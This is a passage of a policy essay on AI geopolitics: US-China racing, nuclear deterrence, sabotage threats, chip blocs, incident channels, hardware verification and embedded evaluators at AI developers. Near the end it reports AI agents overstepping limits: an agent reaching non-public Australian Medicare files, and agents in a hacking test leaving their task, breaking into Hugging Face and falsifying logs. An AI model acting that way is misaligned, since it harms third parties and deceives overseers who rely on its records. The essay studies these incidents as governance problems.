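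Davidson deliberately leaves out what other countries would do with their armies. A country that foresaw its share of the world economy falling from 40 per cent to 2 per cent might well prefer to fight while it still could, as in Powell's account of preventive war. The leader could therefore win by outgrowing the world without starting a war, but its rivals might start one to stop it.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

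In the lag-attack-defence model, the second AGI starts without a defence, but China and the United States already have nuclear weapons. If these remain an effective defence, they protect China against conquest however long the lag is.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025), James Fearon argues that weapons that can destroy cities will remain an effective deterrent. An attacker cannot safely invade a country that can destroy even a few of the attacker's cities. To remove that threat, the attacker would have to find and destroy almost every weapon at once, in an operation it could never properly rehearse.

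Suppose the defender has 100 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is still 63 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one.

Each warhead's chance of working would not be independent of the others' if a single cyberattack could disable them all, so Fearon advises governments to disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks. If AI made missile defence nearly perfect, the weaker side could smuggle small bombs into the other's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI has no way to predict which one he chose until he gives the order. Even a brilliant weapon design has to be funded, manufactured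 and adopted by military organisations before anyone can use it.

Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, though he doubts nuclear war would then be among the five biggest problems. He also thinks discussion becomes pointless if people may credit AI with any power that physics allows. Limiting which powers people may assume is a reasonable rule for planning, but it does not make the excluded powers unlikely.

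*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives a more specific reason for doubt. Countries rely on missile submarines because they are hard to find. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the paper supposes that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the earlier pace, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had entered service. The example still shows a weakness in relying on countermeasures, since a country without comparable AI would have to invent them at the old speed. Fearon would presumably reply that many of the best countermeasures, such as bombs hidden in lorries, need no new science.

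His argument is convincing for the near future, when an attacker would have little reason to risk its own cities on an untested plan. But nuclear deterrence protects less than a full balance of power would. Nuclear weapons may keep foreign armies out of China without stopping its economy from falling behind or its partners from changing sides, and they do nothing for countries that have none. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes instead that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if AGI undermines it, everyone is in grave danger whoever wins.

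Espionage may also help the follower. A country that steals the leader's models and methods shortens its lag, and might do so before the leader has turned a head start of a few months into a usable advantage.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A rival could also try to stop the leader from getting that far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the paper, a state that builds superintelligence will either control it and be able to threaten its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project whichever outcome they expect, and a builder that knows this may hold back.

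In its milder form, sabotage means a cyberattack on the data centres where the AI is training. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the argument also covers physical attacks on computing and energy infrastructure. A rival four months behind must delay the leader by four months to draw level. If the leader gets ahead again, the rival has to repeat the sabotage, and the leader will have learned from the first attack.

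*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, objects that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Unlike a missile launch, which is easy to recognise, an AI project can get slightly better every week without ever crossing a clear line.

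Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They maintain that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and they want measures that would make the resulting threats more stable. They are probably right that a frightened government would consider sabotage. But their argument also requires the leader to expect sabotage to work and to slow down because of it. The RAND objections address that second claim, and they seem to me the stronger part of the debate about physical attacks.

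In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour making American AI resilient enough to survive an attack, so that nobody gains much by attacking it. This conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable. A country that protects its data centres well gives rivals less reason to attack them, but it also escapes the threat that was meant to restrain it.

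### Why a race unsettles the balance

A balance can fail even if no country could really win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China could bring defeat, war or the loss of human control over AI.

AI makes war more likely partly because its capabilities are hard to measure. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading, so both sides might expect to win a war. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer systems. As armies automate, leaders would have less time to discover such mistakes. A weaker country might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent.

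Fear of falling behind adds to the danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government might act hastily in a crisis because it believes its rival could soon disarm it, even if Fearon is right that the rival could not. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis.

They doubt that either country would start a preventive war at present, because officials tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction, destroying the other side's programme might be impossible, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Governments have risked nuclear war before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

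In her chapter of a volume she wrote with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race to AGI might be safer, because the greatest danger lies in a long, murky period beforehand, when each side has to guess what the other can do. Her case for openness is good, but her case for speed is doubtful, because bargains between rivals are hardest to keep when power shifts rapidly.

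The third danger is that a country loses control of its own AI. Building AGI safely takes longer than building it carelessly, so a country in a hurry may skip the work needed to keep its AI under control, and the AI itself could then become the dominant power. This danger has no close parallel in Nozick's story, where the guards belong to an agency and obey it.

A country that stops alone may not avoid this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) observes that in a nuclear stand-off, holding fire preserves the peace as long as both sides can retaliate. But a country that waits in the AGI race does not reduce the risk, because its rival goes ahead anyway. The paper's model assumes that the winner would gain absolute dominance, which Fearon denies.

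*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) studies when self-interest could still lead both countries to stop, and uses a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For example, suppose the winner gains a prize worth 100, two racing countries are equally likely to win it, and the risk is the same whether one country races or both do. Losing or pausing is worth zero, before counting the harm from any catastrophe.

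If both countries race, each can expect 42.5 minus 15 per cent of the loss a catastrophe would cause it. Both would therefore rather pause together if that loss is above about 280. But a country that races alone can expect 85 minus the same amount, so it will still cheat on a pause unless the loss is above about 570. Above that level, neither wants to race if the other has stopped, though each will race if it thinks the other is racing. A pause can then last without enforcement, provided that each country can check what the other is doing.

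It is unclear whether China is racing to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues say that it does not obviously talk or act as if it were, at least in public, and that the story of a race comes mainly from American sources. They also say that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race, citing its decision to let Nvidia, the American chip designer, sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If both countries nevertheless come to believe they are in a race, that belief may start one.

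One proposal is for two rival countries to begin by sharing research on how to keep AI under control, since neither gains if the other loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could share this knowledge without trusting the Soviet Union, because a safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too.

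## American and Chinese AI blocs as territorial division

If neither the United States nor China can use AI to defeat the other, they might divide the world between them. Each would lead an AI bloc, a group of countries that depends on one great power's chips, models and rules. This would resemble Nozick's second outcome if most countries each took all three from a single power. By late 2026 the supply of chips had come fairly close to this pattern, but models and rules had not.

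### Who gets the chips

American companies design the best AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and the US government decides who may buy them. In November 2026, the most advanced AI chip China could import was Nvidia's H200, and it needed a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind". He was defending American policy, so his estimate is not neutral. Donald Trump suggested that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the best, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported.

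The stronger supplier works against Nozick's declining spiral when it turns customers away. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from a Chinese chipmaker such as Huawei, which can then spend the money on better chips. Export controls may keep China behind for years, but they also help a second supplier survive.

The American rules also affect other countries. A Chinese company that cannot import the best chips could rent them in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to stop this. HeadTopics reports that shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

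Such a data centre does not clearly belong to either bloc, because the building is in Malaysia, the chips are American and the tenant may be Chinese. The new rule sorts customers mainly by nationality, whereas in Nozick's story they sorted themselves by where they lived. Location still matters if somebody attacks the building. Early in 2026 Iran targeted American-owned data centres in Gulf Arab countries, according to Chatham House, a British research institute, so a country that hosts one power's machines may become a target for that power's enemies.

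The United States has two programmes that could divide countries more clearly between the blocs. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. A country that bought one would get several layers of its AI systems from the United States. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. Singapore was among the first to sign, but the November licence rule still covered it. Pax Silica may be the core of an American bloc, but its members still don't have free access to American chips.

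China presents its AI plans as open to everyone. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. When a journalist asked in November 2026 about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Openness suits China because it is behind on chips and has more to gain from access than from keeping others out.

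But China is less open with the materials it controls. It had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and its suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Gallium and germanium are used in some chips. Each power can therefore hurt the other by refusing to sell, which gives both a reason to bargain, just as two agencies have a reason to bargain when clients are stranded on both sides of a border.

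### Models and rules that don't follow the border

Models from both powers run in the same countries. In 2025, Singapore's national AI programme built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The American company Airbnb said the same year that it relied heavily on Qwen for customer service. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, and American developers for about 16 per cent.

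The mixing is partly one-sided because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, although anyone there can still download an American open model. Export officials can do little about a file that thousands of people have already copied, even though they can stop a shipment of chips at a port.

American and Chinese models may well continue to be used within the same country, because a model, unlike a protective agency, can be useful without defeating its rivals. A Brazilian hospital that uses Qwen to summarise patients' notes loses nothing when the hospital across the street uses an American model, so neither has a reason to switch.

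The two hospitals may depend on their suppliers to very different degrees. If the first runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers, Beijing can't switch it off, although the hospital will one day want newer models and better chips, so it isn't free of either country. If the second uses an American model over the internet, the company can cut off access, and Washington might order it to. Open models may therefore spread Chinese technology widely without giving China much power over the people who use it. If a bloc means countries that depend on China, counting downloads would overstate its size.

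AI rules follow the border between the blocs least closely. The European Union has its own AI Act, though Chatham House says the EU has temporarily weakened and delayed it. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so Washington is hardly offering its allies common rules. They also talk to Beijing. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中澳總理會晤 雙方同意建AI對話機制* that Australia and China agreed in November 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and uses, and that Singapore and China agreed to cooperate more closely on AI. A company in Singapore might therefore run a Chinese model on American chips under Singaporean law.

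A protective agency's client could not divide his business between agencies in this way, because the agency that wins the fight decides the whole case. AI suppliers usually have nothing to settle with each other. The arrangement becomes difficult when an AI system harms someone and somebody has to judge the case.

### An American agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can act on its own, reached non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia later said the agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. It isn't clear whether any court or government has since judged the case.

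Australia has the best claim to do so, because the files were Australian and, in a territorial division, the local power decides what happens near its own base. Australian law makes unauthorised access to restricted data a crime, but a prosecutor must generally prove that somebody intended it. The agent is not a person, and its developer may never have wanted it to open those files. American law against computer intrusion also depends on intent, so moving the case to the United States would not remove the difficulty.

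Australia would also need evidence and a way to enforce its decision. OpenAI holds most of the records of what its agent did. Those records may be unreliable, since OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia can fine a company that does business there, or stop buying from it, but its police cannot retrain or shut down a model in an American data centre. Its strongest threat is probably commercial, so a country with fewer customers would have less leverage.

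The dispute is between an American company and an American ally, and China has no obvious claim to judge it, so dividing the world into two blocs would not have prevented or settled it. An AI agent can reach a server in Canberra almost as easily as one in California, so no territorial border would contain this kind of harm. People need a rule about who judges the case, just as protective agencies do when their clients live in the same village.

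### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two powers have begun to make such rules with each other, though they have nothing like a shared court. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. They are nearly the same, but the American one calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing said it respected the American wording but kept its own, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

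Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

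Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the United States or China. The Medicare breach would not meet that test because it happened in Australia. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents.

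A little arithmetic shows why that step matters. Suppose an American agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington did it on purpose. Washington would report 90 per cent of accidents, and would disguise 30 per cent of deliberate attacks as accidents by sending a false alert. If an alert arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

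(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.125.

If no alert arrives, the chance rises to 75 per cent, because Beijing would have expected to hear about an accident. If American companies tell their government so little that it can report only 30 per cent of accidents, Beijing's estimate stays at 30 per cent whether or not an alert arrives, and the channel is useless. A good channel also carries a risk, because if an official fails to notice an accident in time, his silence makes it look like an attack.

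Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work in practice.

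Even a written promise would be hard to check. An officer counts as "involved" even with only ten seconds to approve a target that a machine has chosen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions must stay with people. Neither government can watch the other's command rooms to see whether this happens.

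Trump later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI rules for safety and would work on them together, as United Daily News reported in *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*. This is in some tension with his attack on global regulation the same week, though he may see a deal between two leaders as different from a rule that binds everyone.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue in September, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The next round was due on 27 November, but no one has publicly confirmed that it took place. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

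Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could produce. He said China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, the two powers will keep warning each other about accidents without limiting what either builds.

### Hardware that both sides could check

An agreement to develop AI more slowly could help a division last, but only if each side can check that the other is keeping to it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this.

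The proposal would add two parts to the chips that train AI. A guarantee processor would monitor the chip's activity and check it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering. The design would be public, so that American and Chinese engineers could both look for hidden controls. A country could then prove that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model or the data.

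In a companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In one, chips verify what each side has done and governments decide how to respond to a breach. In the other, the chips enforce the rules themselves and accept new rules only with the right digital signatures. Automatic enforcement would avoid the problem that a shared court has no guards to enforce its rulings.

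It would also make the signatures extremely valuable. If Washington or Beijing can sign a change alone, it controls the other's computers. But if both must sign every change, either can keep an outdated limit in force by refusing, the same kind of veto that left the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body without members.

Chips without the new parts are another problem, and a strict limit makes it worse. Suppose a country has 2 million AI chips and the agreement caps a training run at what 1 million of them can do in a hundred days. To exceed that cap in a hundred days using unmonitored chips, the country would have to hide more than half of them. If the cap is 20,000 chips for a hundred days, hiding just over 1 per cent is enough. So the more an agreement would slow AI, the more complete its count of chips must be, including chips bought before the agreement.

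Nobody has yet shown that such an enclosure can withstand a government that owns the chip and has years to work on it. The split in chip supply also makes the scheme harder. When China bought most of its best chips from Nvidia, one design could in principle have covered both countries. As China builds its own, each side will have to inspect the other's factories as well as its data centres. Export controls may be both delaying Chinese AI and removing the common hardware that would make an agreement easiest to check.

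### Promising not to use a lead

The United States might still get well ahead in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask whether it could then persuade its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival. They want this for America's own benefit, to make a preventive war less likely. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than the ability to win.

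A public promise is the simplest method. It constrains the government somewhat, because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 1,000 from trampling China and lose 50 by breaking its word. It would make the promise now and break it later, so China couldn't tell from the promise whether the government was aggressive or peaceful. It could tell only if the penalty for breaking the promise were above 1,000.

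Patell and Guest give two reasons why advanced AI makes such penalties hard to arrange. The first is the power shift problem. A penalty that looks heavy today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich, and other states may have few chances to punish a country that dominates them. American voters also might not mind a broken promise to an adversary. The second, the type shift problem, is that governments change. A president may make a promise sincerely but then lose the next election, or come to enjoy power that no leader has had before.

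They therefore also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted to do it. They discuss measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, and using hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities. These measures do not depend on good faith, but China would have to be sure that no later government could rewrite the rules or replace the hardware.

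In the hardest case, where everyone is certain that the United States will get overwhelming power, Patell and Guest admit that credible restraint would take a great deal of policy work and probably technical breakthroughs. They place more hope in the possibility that China is unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States is about to get it, or whether the United States would use it to trample anyone.

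Suppose China would lose 100 units if the United States trampled it, and 10 from a war that was certain to prevent this. China would attack only if it put the chance of being trampled above 10 per cent. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that overwhelming power is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would use it to trample China, the overall chance is 15 per cent, and China attacks. If safeguards halve the 60 per cent to 30, the overall chance falls to 7.5 per cent, and China does not attack.

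The same measures fail if China becomes certain of the other two points, because the chance is then 30 per cent. This is a serious weakness, because if American AI began to improve itself quickly and visibly, China's doubts would disappear just when restraint was most needed. The strategy is most useful early on, but the habits and institutions it needs take years to build. China might still wait if it expected to catch up later, since the promise would then have to hold for only a few years.

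Private companies complicate this further. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. Even if the US government showed restraint, a reckless American company could still alarm the Chinese government.

### Countries between the blocs

Neither proposal does much for the countries that have to live with whoever wins. Tom Davidson's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* (2026) offers a plan for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Davidson doubts that they could catch up by training their own leading models, so he wants them to secure access to American ones while the United States still needs their help against China.

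Third countries could build data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access, invest in those companies and support American foreign policy. They should also be ready to turn to China if Washington refuses and, as a last resort, to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead of the United States. In the balance-of-power model of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, a third party has this kind of influence as long as the strongest state lacks a majority.

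The threat is least believable from Taiwan, which would suffer most by carrying it out. Taiwan makes the chips, but it relies on American support against China, which claims the island. Japan and South Korea host American troops. The Netherlands, which makes the chipmaking machines, could change customers more easily, but it is also an American ally. Several readers of the plan disliked it, and one feared that encouraging countries to play both sides would cause chaos.

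Davidson's most drastic suggestion is for allies to demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if Washington withdrew access. This would give the allies leverage over the United States even after their chips had stopped mattering. But before acting, they would have to determine, perhaps within hours, whether a cut-off was deliberate or a technical fault.

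If the middle powers fall far behind anyway, Davidson wants them to insist that American superintelligence refuse to crush them. He accepts that this binds the United States only if it cannot retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which would mean permanently handing the AI military and political power. One reader could not see how this handover could happen soon enough to reassure the middle powers and late enough not to be reckless. That objection seems right, and it leaves the plan depending almost entirely on its first part. Another reader thought the middle powers would do better to press for a long ban on such AI, though Davidson treats a ban as a stopgap.

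Chatham House looks at a less dramatic course, in which more countries build their own AI or buy it from a wider range of suppliers. Customers would have more choice, and neither Washington nor Beijing could do as much damage by cutting them off. India, for example, has a growing market for government systems suited to developing countries. These gains require only a system good enough to fall back on, not one that matches the best American model.

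Independence, however, may require companies to pay what Chatham House calls a "sovereignty premium" for local products that are worse than foreign ones, and some markets might never catch up. Changing suppliers can also create new security holes. Some exporters might advertise a lack of safeguards, and Chatham House thinks Russia could profit from selling dangerous systems that more careful companies withhold.

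A cleaner separation could also make attacks more tempting. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which investigators linked to Russia, was aimed at Ukraine but spread around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. It hit Russian-linked companies too. Fear of such accidents restrains governments that share systems with their enemies, and Chatham House expects some of that restraint to weaken as they disconnect. If American and Chinese AI separated completely, the two powers might have fewer everyday quarrels, as protective agencies do once their clients have sorted themselves by territory, but each could attack the other's systems with less fear of damaging its own.

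## A federation of AI developers

The leading American AI developers cannot divide the world by territory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to the same customers, sometimes in the same office, and one company's agent can reach another's server almost instantly. They are therefore in the position of Nozick's evenly matched agencies, whose clients live side by side. To settle their conflicts without one absorbing the rest, they need something like his third outcome.

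### How far the comparison goes

In this comparison the developers are the agencies, and each polices its own models much as an agency disciplines its own clients. They could disagree about who is to blame when a model breaks into somebody's computers, whether a new model is safe enough to release, or, if they had agreed to slow down, whether one of them was cheating. Such disagreements can be sincere, because one developer may worry most about releasing a dangerous model and another about withholding a useful one, just as honest agencies differ over how to balance the risk of convicting the innocent against the risk of acquitting the guilty.

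The obvious candidates for the third judge are outside evaluators, research groups that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. METR, an American nonprofit, is one of the best known.

AI developers differ most from protective agencies in enforcement. A protective agency has guards, but Anthropic cannot send anyone to shut down an OpenAI data centre. It can publish what it knows or refuse to do business with OpenAI. Nvidia has more leverage than any developer because it could stop selling chips to a company that broke the rules, although Google also designs its own chips.

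The main difference between AI developers and Nozick's agencies is that developers already operate under states. A court can fine OpenAI, and the police can arrest its managers. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) list other powers governments have over AI companies, such as breaking them up under competition law, restricting their supply of chips or cutting them off from the electricity grid. So developers don't need a shared court to prevent violence between them. They also can't set up any court they like, because the law limits what competitors may agree on.

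This difference could shrink. Singh and Reuel note that the British East India Company had a private army and collected taxes, and that AI companies can threaten to move abroad or keep governments in the dark about how their models work. A government would find it hard to punish a developer if its own army and tax office ran on that developer's models and no other supplier could replace them, and harder still if officials could not tell what the developer's unreleased models could do. But to escape punishment, the developer would also need a way to stop soldiers from entering its data centres, and no developer has one today. For now, governments have the power to judge AI developers and must decide how much of it to use.

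### What the developers have promised

OpenAI made one of the earliest promises of this kind in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it left the details to later agreements. In 2018 it was a nonprofit laboratory with few competitors. It has never announced that a rival met the test, and by 2026 it was competing with Anthropic for the same customers. The promise is now mainly of historical interest because no outsider can make OpenAI keep it.

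Later arrangements gave outsiders a larger role. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, is a useful yardstick for them. Developers would stop work on a model that failed tests for dangerous capabilities and resume only once it met certain safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions. In the loosest, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, the developers agree to pause together. In the third, one auditor tests every developer's models, and all developers pause if any model fails. In the last, the law requires the tests and the pause.

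The Frontier Model Forum falls short of even the second version. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Its members share information about threats and develop common methods. In a technical report, the Forum says that when a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer should apply safeguards, test them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors can support this process, but the developer makes the decision. Each developer is therefore like a protective agency that tries its own clients, and the Forum has no power to overrule it.

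In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* drew attention to the speed of AI development. A letter like this doesn't establish a judge, and a company that signs one and then ignores it risks only its reputation.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

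Anthropic's version began in October. Six METR employees received desks, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, to which METR can object publicly. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing what Anthropic has written about the risk of chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

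OpenAI named four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from them for security or intellectual property reasons and may choose which employees they talk to. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo did secure the right to explain the limits of its work in public, so readers of its reports should at least learn what it could not check.

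Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of what Altman had pledged. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as a way of keeping a different, weaker promise it had made at the White House. His reading seems fair, because a company that can choose whom its assessors interview has not given them the access of an employee, who can talk to any colleague.

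If METR found that Anthropic had broken one of its safety commitments, it could tell the public, but nobody would be obliged to act. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors report to a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, whereas METR has no such regulator to report to. The developers also choose their own evaluators, as a defendant in Rothbard's system might choose an arbitrator, except that no opposing party has to accept the developer's choice.

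METR now works inside two rival companies, but its terms differ between them, so the arrangement is less like the single auditor in *Coordinated Pausing* than it might seem. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team at Anthropic is sealed off even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, and that Anthropic withholds its architecture partly because evaluators may also work for competitors. These precautions are a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but they make it hard for METR to compare the two companies, which a common judge would have to do.

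### The White House accord and two Californian bills

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control at every company that trains frontier models. The company monitors its models, including for attempts to get into other people's systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

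The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each of the six companies could therefore hire a different auditor and be held to a different standard. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set themselves at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They are to hire the auditor and form the internal team by the end of 2026, and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

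If a company breaks the accord, an auditor it pays and a committee of its own directors will be the first to judge it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalty. A public promise can still have legal effects beyond its written terms. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that regulators or private parties might sue a signatory for deceiving the public, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission might act if a listed company misled its investors. Insurers, customers and courts might also come to treat the four layers as the ordinary standard of care, even for companies that never signed. Ordinary courts would then be enforcing the federation's rules, an advantage Nozick's agencies could not have.

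Two bills in California's legislature proposed regulating the people and organisations that assess AI systems. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm the model caused, but could have lost the certificate if it stopped meeting the standards. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about them. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

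SB 813 is ingenious because it gives developers a reason to accept a judge without forcing them to. One obvious weakness is that if several organisations can issue the certificate, a developer will prefer a lenient one, and the protection from lawsuits makes leniency more valuable. Like the accord, the arrangement depends on how well the state enforces it, since the attorney general would have to notice the leniency and withdraw the organisation's licence.

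### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how these arrangements work when something goes wrong. While OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, a large group of them worked together, left their assigned task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. In Nozick's framework, the nearest equivalent would be a protective agency whose guards go on a raid that nobody ordered.

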